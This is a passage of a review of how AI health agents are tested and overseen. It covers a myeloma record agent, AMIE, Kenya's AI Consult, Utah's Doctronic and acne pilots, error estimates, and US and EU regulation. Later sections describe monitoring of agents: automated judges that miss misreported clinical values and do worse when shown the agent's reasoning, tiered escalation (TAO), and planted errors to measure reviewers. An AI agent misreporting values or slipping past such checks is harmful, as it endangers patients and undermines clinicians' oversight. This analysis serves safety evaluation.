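The skill library accounts for most of the agent's overall lead. Adding it to repeated retrieval brought that method within 1.1 points of the agent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Removing it from the agent lowered the agent's score by 3.0 points, while removing any other single component lowered the score by at most 0.4.

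On the longest records, adding the skill library to repeated retrieval raised the score by only 1.5 points, and the agent scored another 10.3 points higher. Planning and step-by-step searching should help most on these records, but the test had at most 50 questions about ten patients, so the 10.3-point gap is about five questions. The agent's advantage also depended on the model. With Gemma 4 31B, the agent scored 81.6%, slightly below repeated retrieval at 82.4%.

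### Similar error rates, more serious errors

The senior haematologist reviewed all 115 answers from one run that differed from the reference. Fifty were not errors by the agent, because 39 were defensible and in 11 the reference was wrong. Another 57 were clear errors, and the remaining eight were partly correct or had no valid answer. Moll and colleagues compared the clear errors with the cases where the two oncologists had originally disagreed because of a substantive difference or a mistake. They counted an error as clinically significant if it would be expected to change a doctor's decision.

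| | Agent's errors | Experts' disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant | 33 (7.0%) | 12 (2.6%) |
| Clinically insignificant | 24 (5.1%) | 52 (11.1%) |
| Total, out of 469 questions | 57 (12.2%) | 64 (13.6%) |

The totals are similar, but 58% of the agent's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the experts' disagreements. The comparison also favours the agent, because either of two experts could be wrong on each question. If exactly one of them was wrong in each disagreement, the average expert erred on 32 questions (6.8%) and made a significant error on six (1.3%). The agent's rate of significant errors would then be more than five times the average expert's. The true ratio is probably smaller, since two experts can make the same mistake without disagreeing, and the haematologist reviewed a run in which the agent did worse than usual.

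Significant errors were about equally common at every level of difficulty. They occurred in 7.0% of the single-record questions, 6.7% of those about events over time and 7.8% of those that required applying criteria. Restricting the agent to simple lookups would therefore not have made it much safer.

Citations only partly protect doctors against an agent's wrong answers. Reviewers checked 48 answers that matched the reference and 48 that did not. The cited documents fully supported all of the matching answers, but they also fully supported 26 of the others, some of which may have been defensible. Where support was missing altogether, the agent had usually failed to retrieve a relevant document, and a doctor who read only the citations wouldn't see that document either.

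A smaller study, *Multimodal reasoning agent for enhanced ophthalmic decision-making* (Zhuang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), also found an advantage for a structured system. It tested a fixed pipeline on past cases from 30 eye patients. Senior doctors rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of trainee specialists, and its treatment plans more highly. The study adds little about difficult cases because only three patients had rare diseases and some percentages don't match the counts beside them.

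### Interviews before an appointment

AMIE, Google's conversational system, interviews patients by text. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 patients who had urgent appointments at a primary-care practice in Boston. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 models. It kept a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and used them to choose its next question. A doctor watched every conversation live, could stop it, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. Each patient saw a clinician within five days.

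No supervising doctor stopped a conversation, but in three cases the doctor added a question to rule out an emergency, advice on when to seek emergency care, or a correction after AMIE described a past operation as upcoming. Two patients missed their appointments. For the other 98, researchers determined the final diagnosis from the medical record eight weeks later. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%.

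The 56% is a closer comparison than the 90% with Mohamed and colleagues' simulated consultations, where the best model reached 41.9%, because that test accepted only one diagnosis. It also used exam cases, and urgent-care complaints are often simpler. The clinicians had received AMIE's list before the appointment, and in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE's suggestions could have influenced the diagnosis that researchers used to judge it.

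In earlier studies with actors, AMIE was better than primary-care doctors at diagnosis and planning. With real patients in Boston, doctors who didn't know the source of each plan rated AMIE and the clinicians as similar overall, but considered AMIE's plans less practical and less cost-effective. The earlier studies had limited doctors to typing, whereas the Boston clinicians could examine the patient, read the record and use AMIE's transcript, which probably explains much of the change.

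Real patients also introduced noise that written cases seldom contain. Two people left the study during the interview because they wanted to discuss a different concern from the one recorded as the reason for their visit. One concern involved pregnancy and the other mental health, both of which the study excluded.

AMIE's confidence was a poor guide to which cases needed checking. It rose during conversations whether or not the final list of diagnoses was right, and further questions didn't improve the list in conversations where it ended up wrong. Brodeur and colleagues compare this with premature closure in doctors.

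Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits, and for 16 of these they reported having had no chance to read the AMIE transcript or summary. For the other 44, they found the material helpful in 75% of visits and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. A plan that relies on clinicians to catch AMIE's errors would have to give them time to read its output.

### A second opinion on clinicians' notes

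Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. When a clinical officer finishes part of the electronic notes, such as the diagnosis, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o. The model returns a green, yellow or red rating with advice. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can reject the advice. AI Consult is not an agent in the usual sense, because each review is a single response and the model doesn't gather information or change the record.

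*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool. The study was not randomised, and most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients.

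The main question was whether treatment failed within 14 days. It did for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The unadjusted odds ratio is

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08

which slightly favours the officers without the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, it became 0.77, which favours the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The direction probably changed because the two groups worked at different clinics. At one clinic, for example, officers without the tool saw 585 of the patients and officers with it saw 90. The adjusted result is compatible with 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients or with one more, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

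Experts reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they considered the recorded treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool. However, the tool had prompted officers to complete their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Antibiotic prescribing for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure and child malnutrition did not clearly change.

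Clinicians' responses to the advice may partly explain why notes improved but outcomes did not change. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28.4%.

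GPT-4o's alerts were thus mostly sound in ordinary clinics, even though irrelevant sentences easily misled the same model on exam questions. The tasks differ, since in the clinics the officer had already selected the facts and most patients had common illnesses. A test of the model alone would also not have shown that sound advice often went unused.

Some patients may still have benefited. One Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and that a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A few such cases among thousands of visits would barely change the average.

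### Chatbots without a clinician

Members of the public are less likely than clinicians to recognise bad advice. In the Oxford trial, the randomised study that Mohamed and colleagues cite, people using chatbots identified the condition in medical scenarios less than half as often as the models did alone. The models had enough knowledge when they received the full scenario, so much of the drop in performance must have come from the exchange between person and chatbot. A person might leave out a decisive symptom or fail to recognise the right answer among several suggestions.

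An agent that asks its own questions, as AMIE does, might reduce the first problem. AMIE's results don't show whether it does, because a doctor debriefed every patient. The Oxford participants also worked from scenarios, and people with real symptoms may describe them better or worse.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic comes closest to an agent at work in ordinary care. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask it to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. It verifies the person's identity, checks the earlier prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and then recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. A doctor still had to approve every recommendation in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

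Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. Per 100 requests, they amount to roughly the following:

| Doctronic's decision | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 66 | 6, because the doctor wanted more information |
| Pass to a doctor (28) | 19 | 9, because the doctor thought it too cautious |

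The first reviewing doctor therefore agreed with about 91% of the recommended renewals. The rate rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either of two doctors approved it. But the second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had not approved, so this review could only raise the rate. A second review of the approved renewals might have found some that should have waited.

The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Healthesystems reports that the first phase covers 250 patients, so these percentages are probably based on about 250 people at most.

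Agreement between Doctronic and a doctor is weak evidence when both rely on the same incomplete record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that Doctronic uses Surescripts, a record of dispensed drugs that doesn't reliably include laboratory results, new diagnoses or hospital notes. If a hospital stops a drug, the prescription may still look active in Surescripts. A reviewing doctor who sees only the dispensing record and the patient's answers could approve the renewal for the same reason Doctronic recommended it.

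The memorandum points out that pharmacists, telehealth services and busy clinics also renew prescriptions with limited information. It argues that the list of eligible drugs already excludes those for which a full record matters most. Yet it recommends removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can lower potassium. These recommendations suggest that renewing some of the listed drugs safely did require information that Doctronic might not have.

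After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to manipulate the system could exploit, and the state had no robust evidence of benefit. An error could also go unnoticed for some time, because the doctor who first prescribed a drug may not know about the renewal. Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell that doctor, Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports.

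Since October 2026, a newer pilot in Utah has gone further by letting Nolla Health's system choose and prescribe acne creams and gels from photographs and a medical history. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the system sends prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. This second stage would test an agent acting alone, though with low-risk drugs.

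### Harms and settings that these studies miss

Small studies can't rule out rare harms. If a harmful event has probability p in each consultation, the chance of seeing none in n independent consultations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the rates that remain plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

None of the 100 AMIE conversations was stopped, but the true rate could still be about 3%. The Boston practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, so at that rate, about 43 conversations would have been stopped if every patient had used AMIE.

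The Kenyan trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. Its researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Supervision protects patients but hides how an agent would perform without it. The chance of harm in a supervised study is

P(dangerous error) × P(supervisor misses it) × P(harm if missed)

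Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in 2% of cases and the supervisor catches 95% of those errors. Among 1,000 patients, the agent would make 20 dangerous errors and one would get through. A study that reports only harm to patients could make the agent look 20 times as safe as it is, so studies need to count the errors that supervisors corrected separately. In Utah, for example, about six of every 100 requests were renewals that Doctronic recommended and the first doctor held back. If doctors had reviewed requests only afterwards, those prescriptions would have reached the pharmacy.

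The choice of patients also matters. The AMIE study required participants to have a laptop or desktop computer and good English, and excluded anyone staff had judged to need emergency care. None of the participants turned out to need it, so the study didn't test whether AMIE would recognise a real emergency. People over 60 made more than half of the practice's urgent visits, but 51% of participants were under 50. Supervisors noticed that older patients, with longer drug lists and more complicated histories, often took longer to interview.

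These results also don't carry over easily to places with poorer records. In Munich, researchers had matched 1,054 variant names for laboratory tests to standard codes before the agent searched for them. Without that work, a search for albumin could miss results filed under "albumin sm" or "albumin l". Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and regularly audited its clinicians' work. A clinic with paper notes or missing test results might have more to gain from help, but the agent would have less information to work with.

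## What the failures require of a deployed health agent

A clinic or company can find out which errors its agent makes before releasing it, and decide how to catch them. The table covers seven failures that recur across the tests.

| Failure | Test that reveals it | Safeguard | Evidence that the safeguard works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting detail | Add an irrelevant sentence and see whether the answer changes | The model rewrites the case without irrelevant parts and answers from the rewrite | Gained 15 points for one small model on exam questions, but almost nothing where the rewrite kept the distractor |
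| Unsupported request | Pair each answerable question with one the record can't answer | Training that rewards declining only when the agent has found what is missing | Raised Qwen3-14B from 5.9% to 62.6% on unsupported questions about old records |
| Wrong-patient data | Return another patient's results to a search | Software compares the patient reference in each result with the request | Removing MedGuard's checks on reads, including this one, cost three models 6.5 to 15.6 points |
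| Uncertain write | Make a write request time out, sometimes after the server has saved it | Software compares the patient's orders before and after | No duplicates in the main test, but no successes when saved orders were slow to appear |
| Stopping too early | Hide decisive facts behind questions and tests, and count how many the agent obtains | A separate step checks the evidence and sends the agent back for what is missing | Raised GPT-5-mini from 23% to 42% on difficult cases with simulated patients |
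| False consensus | Give one agent a wrong reading and see whether the others repeat it | Each agent examines the source before seeing the others' answers | The audits of agent discussions did not test this |
| Outdated memory | Change a dose, then ask for the current one weeks later | The agent rereads the record before using a remembered value | Unknown, because the HealthJev study published only a combined score |

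The evidence is strongest for fixed software rules about identity and writes, but their effect varies by model. On tasks with data from outside MedAgentBench, Zhan and colleagues found that MedGuard raised GPT-OSS-20B's successes from 519 to 726 out of 732 and eliminated its 62 unsafe states, but cut Qwen3.5-9B's successes by more than a third. On tasks that varied the conditions for a decision, Ministral-3-8B succeeded more often overall with MedGuard, but its unsafe states rose from 172 to 307 in the 504 runs that required a write. A developer who changes the model therefore needs to repeat the tests and report completed tasks and unsafe changes separately.

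Where the fault occurs also matters. In the main test, a brief outage could hit one of MedGuard's own preliminary checks and leave the agent's request unaffected. When Zhan and colleagues aimed the outage at the agent's request instead, GPT-OSS-20B did 2.75 points worse with the guard than without it. Extra checking does not necessarily increase token use. In one comparison of four models, the guard made more tool calls but reduced token use by 18% to 37%.

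Developers should set the pass mark before testing. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a serious error in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, they would need about 3,000 independent runs with no serious errors. Repeating 30 cases 100 times each would not be enough, because an agent can handle those 30 reliably and fail on others.

### An estimate for 1,000 requests

Suppose a clinic's agent receives 1,000 requests, and the record can't support an answer to 200 of them. Suppose also that the agent does as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in EHR-RobustGym, where Qiao and colleagues measured success rates of 83.4% on ordinary requests and 58.4% on unsupported ones. The number it mishandles is

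800 × (1 − 0.834) + 200 × (1 − 0.584) ≈ 133 + 83 = 216

If reviewers catch 80% of these, about 43 remain. The unsupported requests are a fifth of the total but cause nearly two-fifths of the failures.

The 200 and the 80% are assumed, not measured. The calculation also assumes that reviewers see every answer, catch both kinds of failure equally well, and never replace a right answer with a wrong one. The table shows how many failures would remain under other assumptions.

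| Unsupported requests per 1,000 | Mishandled | Left if reviewers catch 80% | Left if reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 179 | 36 | 89 |
| 200 | 216 | 43 | 108 |
| 400 | 266 | 53 | 133 |

Within these ranges, the reviewers' catch rate matters much more than the share of unsupported requests. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to check for supporting evidence raised its success rates to 84.9% and 61.6%. That would reduce the 216 failures to 198, and 40 would remain after review. Raising the reviewers' catch rate from 80% to 85% would leave 32 failures without any change to the agent.

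Some of the 43 remaining failures are harmless in themselves. Gemini declined about 62% of the unsupported requests, so roughly 7 of the 83 failures on such requests would be refusals it made without finding the evidence for them. Half of the benchmark's questions concern groups of patients, and a wrong average for a group may not affect anyone's treatment.

An error injures a patient only if it is also serious enough to change a decision, someone acts on it, and the patient is vulnerable to the change. If 58% of the errors could change a doctor's decision, as in the Munich myeloma study, about 25 of the 43 would be that serious. A wrong potassium value might still do no harm if the doctor repeats the test before changing the dose. But a single error could do harm more than once if the agent stores it in memory and reuses it.

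### How much an agent should do alone

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, suggested a way to rank such risks in August 2026. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, rates a function both by how independently it acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, lists four degrees of independence. Applied to a person who feels well and has a potassium of 5.7, they might look like this:

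| Degree of independence | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Information that doesn't direct action | Shows the result, its date and the trend |
| Information that directs action | Tells the person to have a repeat test within 14 days |
| Supervised action | Prepares the test order and waits for a clinician's approval |
| Fully autonomous action | Orders the test itself |

Two health agents can act equally independently but pose different risks. A blood test ordered by mistake means an unnecessary needle stick and some lost time for the patient, while wrongly stopping a heart drug such as ramipril could put them in hospital. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from a business lobby whose members include device makers, supports weighing both an agent's independence and the harm its mistakes could cause.

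The main argument for letting agents act alone on narrow, reversible tasks is that requiring approval burdens clinicians and can delay care. A clinician who approves hundreds of routine test orders has less time for patients and may stop reading the orders carefully. A delay in approving a needed test can also harm the patient. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* argues more broadly that today's narrow uses of language models in health care leave much of the models' potential unused, because clinical work involves many linked steps.

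A simple comparison shows when review is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that the agent makes an error, c the share of errors that reviewers catch, H the average harm from an uncaught error and R the cost of one review, including delay. Review is worthwhile if

p × c × H > R

Suppose 5% of repeat-test orders are unnecessary, each unnecessary test wastes 20 minutes of staff and patient time, and reviewers catch 80% of them. Reviewing an order then saves 0.8 minutes on average, so a two-minute review takes more time than it saves. A wrong dose of ramipril could lead to a hospital stay of several days, so reviewing dose changes would be worthwhile even if errors were much rarer.

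The argument for having clinicians approve every action is that p and H are poorly known. The Munich agent made significant errors about as often on simple lookups as on harder questions, so a narrow task is not necessarily safe. Reversing an error also depends on someone noticing it in time. Staff can cancel a duplicate potassium order only until a nurse gives the dose. Omissions are even harder to reverse, because nothing in the record prompts anyone to look for a referral the agent should have made.

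A clinic can reconcile the two positions by using approval to gather evidence. It would start by reviewing every action and recording every correction, then let the agent act alone on one type of action once enough cases had shown a low error rate. Ordering a repeat test might qualify early, but changing a dose would need far more evidence, and a good record on test orders would not count toward it. Utah's acne pilot loosens review in a similar way after 100 prescriptions, although 100 prescriptions without a serious error would still be compatible with a true serious-error rate of 3%.

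### What review costs and what it misses

At two minutes each, reviewing 1,000 actions would take more than 33 hours. An automated judge could reduce this by passing on only the suspicious ones. With s for the share of faulty actions that the judge flags, f for the share of correct actions it flags and π for the share of all actions that are faulty, the share of warnings that are real is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

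Ghafouri estimated that only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of actions were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. That judge flagged 85% of faulty runs and slightly under 3% of correct ones. Of 1,000 actions with ten faults, it would send about 34 to a clinician, and eight or nine of those would be faulty. Reviewing all 34 would take a little over an hour, but the clinician would not see the one or two faults that the judge missed. Clinicians would also learn that most warnings are false, which could make them less attentive to the real ones.

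Reviewers may also lack time, as some clinicians did in the Boston study of AMIE. If busy clinicians approve without checking carefully, the approval step would add delay without catching many errors.

Clinicians who do read the advice may defer to it when it is wrong. Faruq and Deoras call this "automation bias" in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation for the FDA. They also use the term for cases where a clinician fails to act because the software raised no alert. They say urgency makes the bias worse because there is less time to consider other information.

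Evidence that looks convincing, such as the citations behind some of the Munich agent's wrong answers, can also encourage reviewers to defer to the agent. Kenyan clinicians, by contrast, often didn't fully follow sound advice. So a clinic can't assume its reviewers will accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

The clinic can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors among the recommendations they see, much as Ghafouri did with automated judges. It would have to intercept any planted error before it reached a patient. If reviewers caught 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. In the example of 1,000 requests, that range would leave between 24 and 71 failures uncaught. Planted errors should include plausible ones, such as a correct potassium value from the wrong hospital stay, because a catch rate measured only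 on obvious errors, such as tenfold overdoses, would be too high.

### Tiered checking

Instead of giving every case the same scrutiny, a system can send riskier ones to further reviewers. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built such a system, called TAO, from language-model agents with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. It works in four steps:

1. One agent chooses the roles that a case needs, and another assigns them to up to three tiers.
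2. Each first-tier agent gives a risk level, its confidence, its reasons and a yes-or-no recommendation on escalation.
3. If any agent in the tier recommends escalation, or the tier agrees on it after discussion, the case goes to the next tier. That tier can accept it or return it with feedback.
4. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions and makes the decision.

With η_i = 1 if agent i recommends escalation, η_group = 1 if the tier as a whole does, and g = 1 if the next tier accepts the case, the rule is

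escalate if (any η_i = 1 or η_group = 1) and g = 1

The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on four benchmarks. Higher scores are better. Both the single model and TAO's final agent received a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Single model | Best alternative | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Appropriate responses to prompts designed to expose unsafe behaviour | 49.6 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
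| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 91.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Medical Triage | Choices that match a specified ethical outlook | 55.2 | 57.1 | 62.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resistance to manipulation through images and text | 86.3 | 89.2 | 90.3 |

TAO's leads on SafetyBench and MM-SafetyBench are smaller than the reported variation in its own scores. TAO also had the highest score on a fifth benchmark, MedSafetyBench, but the paper's text describes lower scores as safer. None of the five tests whether an agent notices a stale result or a request that the record can't support, so the results are weak evidence of how well tiers would catch such failures.

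The experiments that changed the tiers are more useful for design. Removing the first-tier agents reduced safety the most. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, while putting the weakest there was less safe. This makes sense because later tiers see only the cases that the first tier escalates. If the first tier escalates 60% of dangerous cases and later tiers catch 95% of those, they catch 57% of the total. If the first tier escalates 90% and weaker later tiers catch 80% of those, they catch 72% of the total.

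Risk also seems to be a better reason to escalate a case than low confidence. TAO's agents often requested human review when they were highly confident, mostly because they rated the risk as high or critical. AMIE's confidence predicted its errors poorly, so a system that escalated only uncertain cases would have missed many errors. In an additional study by Kim and colleagues, clinician feedback raised TAO's accuracy in medical triage from 40% to 60%.

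Adding a different kind of reviewer helps more than adding more of the same kind. In Ghafouri's study, combining six judges raised the measure of skill only from 0.81 to 0.85, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the faults and a majority of the judges caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. The judges had the most trouble with misreported clinical values, and a majority flagged only 35% of them. In nine of 40 sampled verdicts where a judge wrongly called a run safe, the judge's explanation acknowledged the contradiction with the record.

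Showing the judges the agent's reasoning made them worse at detecting misreported values, lowering the measure by 0.18. For the potassium agent, fixed rules could first check the patient, date, unit and dose. A language-model judge could then examine the tool results without seeing the agent's explanation, and a clinician could review every dose change regardless of what the first two checks found.

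### What US and EU rules require

Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. According to Faruq and Deoras, software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
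- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations instead of replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that gives a single specific recommendation fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, partly because of automation bias.

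The exclusion doesn't cover an agent that answers a patient's own question about potassium, because the user isn't a health professional. If the agent meets the legal definition of a device, the FDA's device policies apply. Some software for clinicians is also a device. One of the FDA's examples is software that uses information such as daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict whether heart-failure patients will need hospital care. An update could easily add such a function to a health-management agent.

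None of the four conditions requires a test with missing, contradictory or faulty data. The closest provision is a recommendation that the software show relevant "knowns/unknowns" about the patient. A developer could follow this recommendation by displaying "no potassium result since March" and never test whether the agent gives advice anyway.

The discussion paper may eventually lead to stricter requirements. It covers assessing a product's competence before sale, monitoring it afterwards and the special problems of agents, according to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*. But it only lists 26 questions, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that tools for patients may need stronger controls, because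 patients are less able to recognise errors.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, clinicians and companies submitted hundreds of comments. The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

EU law comes closer to requiring robustness. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Such software must perform reliably and repeatably, and its maker must reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from interaction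 with people or other systems. Article 14 requires makers to design for human oversight and mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

A maker could hardly show this resilience without some testing under noise, but neither law specifies which faults to test, how many runs to do or what score counts as a pass. Under the original AI Act, these duties would apply to medical devices from August 2027. In 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them and changing how the act applies to devices, so developers need to check the current text before planning a release.

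### Better benchmarks

With neither the FDA's conditions nor the EU laws specifying a test, much depends on the benchmarks that developers choose. In *PLOS Medicine* in July 2026, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather proposed that benchmarks assess the whole course of an agent's decisions in three respects:

- **Action appropriateness:** whether each step is clinically sensible at that point.
- **Process safety:** whether the agent avoids unsafe steps, such as recommending a treatment without checking for reasons not to give it.
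- **Resource stewardship:** whether it avoids unnecessary tests, referrals and costs.

A process score can catch failures that an outcome score misses. Among 587 unaltered runs that MedAgentBench's grader accepted, Ghafouri reports nine in which a stricter checker found that the agent correctly placed no order but never retrieved the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. The same behaviour would be dangerous for a patient who needed an order. Resource stewardship covers the opposite fault, since an agent could otherwise avoid stopping too early by ordering every available test.

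Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather also recommend replacing the single correct answer with an acceptable range of practice, based on sources such as expert consensus, guidelines and simulated consultations. This would be fairer to an agent that averages glucose readings in a reasonable but unexpected way, or orders heart tests for a woman whose chest pain turns out to be from panic. They acknowledge that such benchmarks would be expensive, and that developers might train agents to score well without making them more useful. They want stricter evaluation for agents that do clinical work more autonomously.

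The proposals don't specifically call for tests under noise. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* comes nearer by asking for measures of appropriate escalation and of how performance deteriorates under uncertainty. The two ideas fit together. A benchmark could present each case in a clean version and in several altered ones, such as with a missing result, a contradictory result or a tool that times out. With S for the success rate over repeated runs, the loss from each alteration would be

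loss = S(clean) − S(altered)

For an altered case, success might mean asking a question or handing the case to a clinician. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* suggests that an agent is ready to decide only when it has sufficient information and has addressed conflicts, acknowledged uncertainty and considered the patient's values. If one potassium result is 6.1 and the next is 4.9, an agent that reports either number without explaining the difference would fail this standard.

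When the data are noisy, a wide range of acceptable decisions can hide an agent's error. For example, experts might agree that either repeating a patient's potassium test or pausing ramipril would be reasonable. An agent that read another patient's result could choose either one and pass. The benchmark would therefore need to check which evidence the agent used as well as whether its decision fell within the range.
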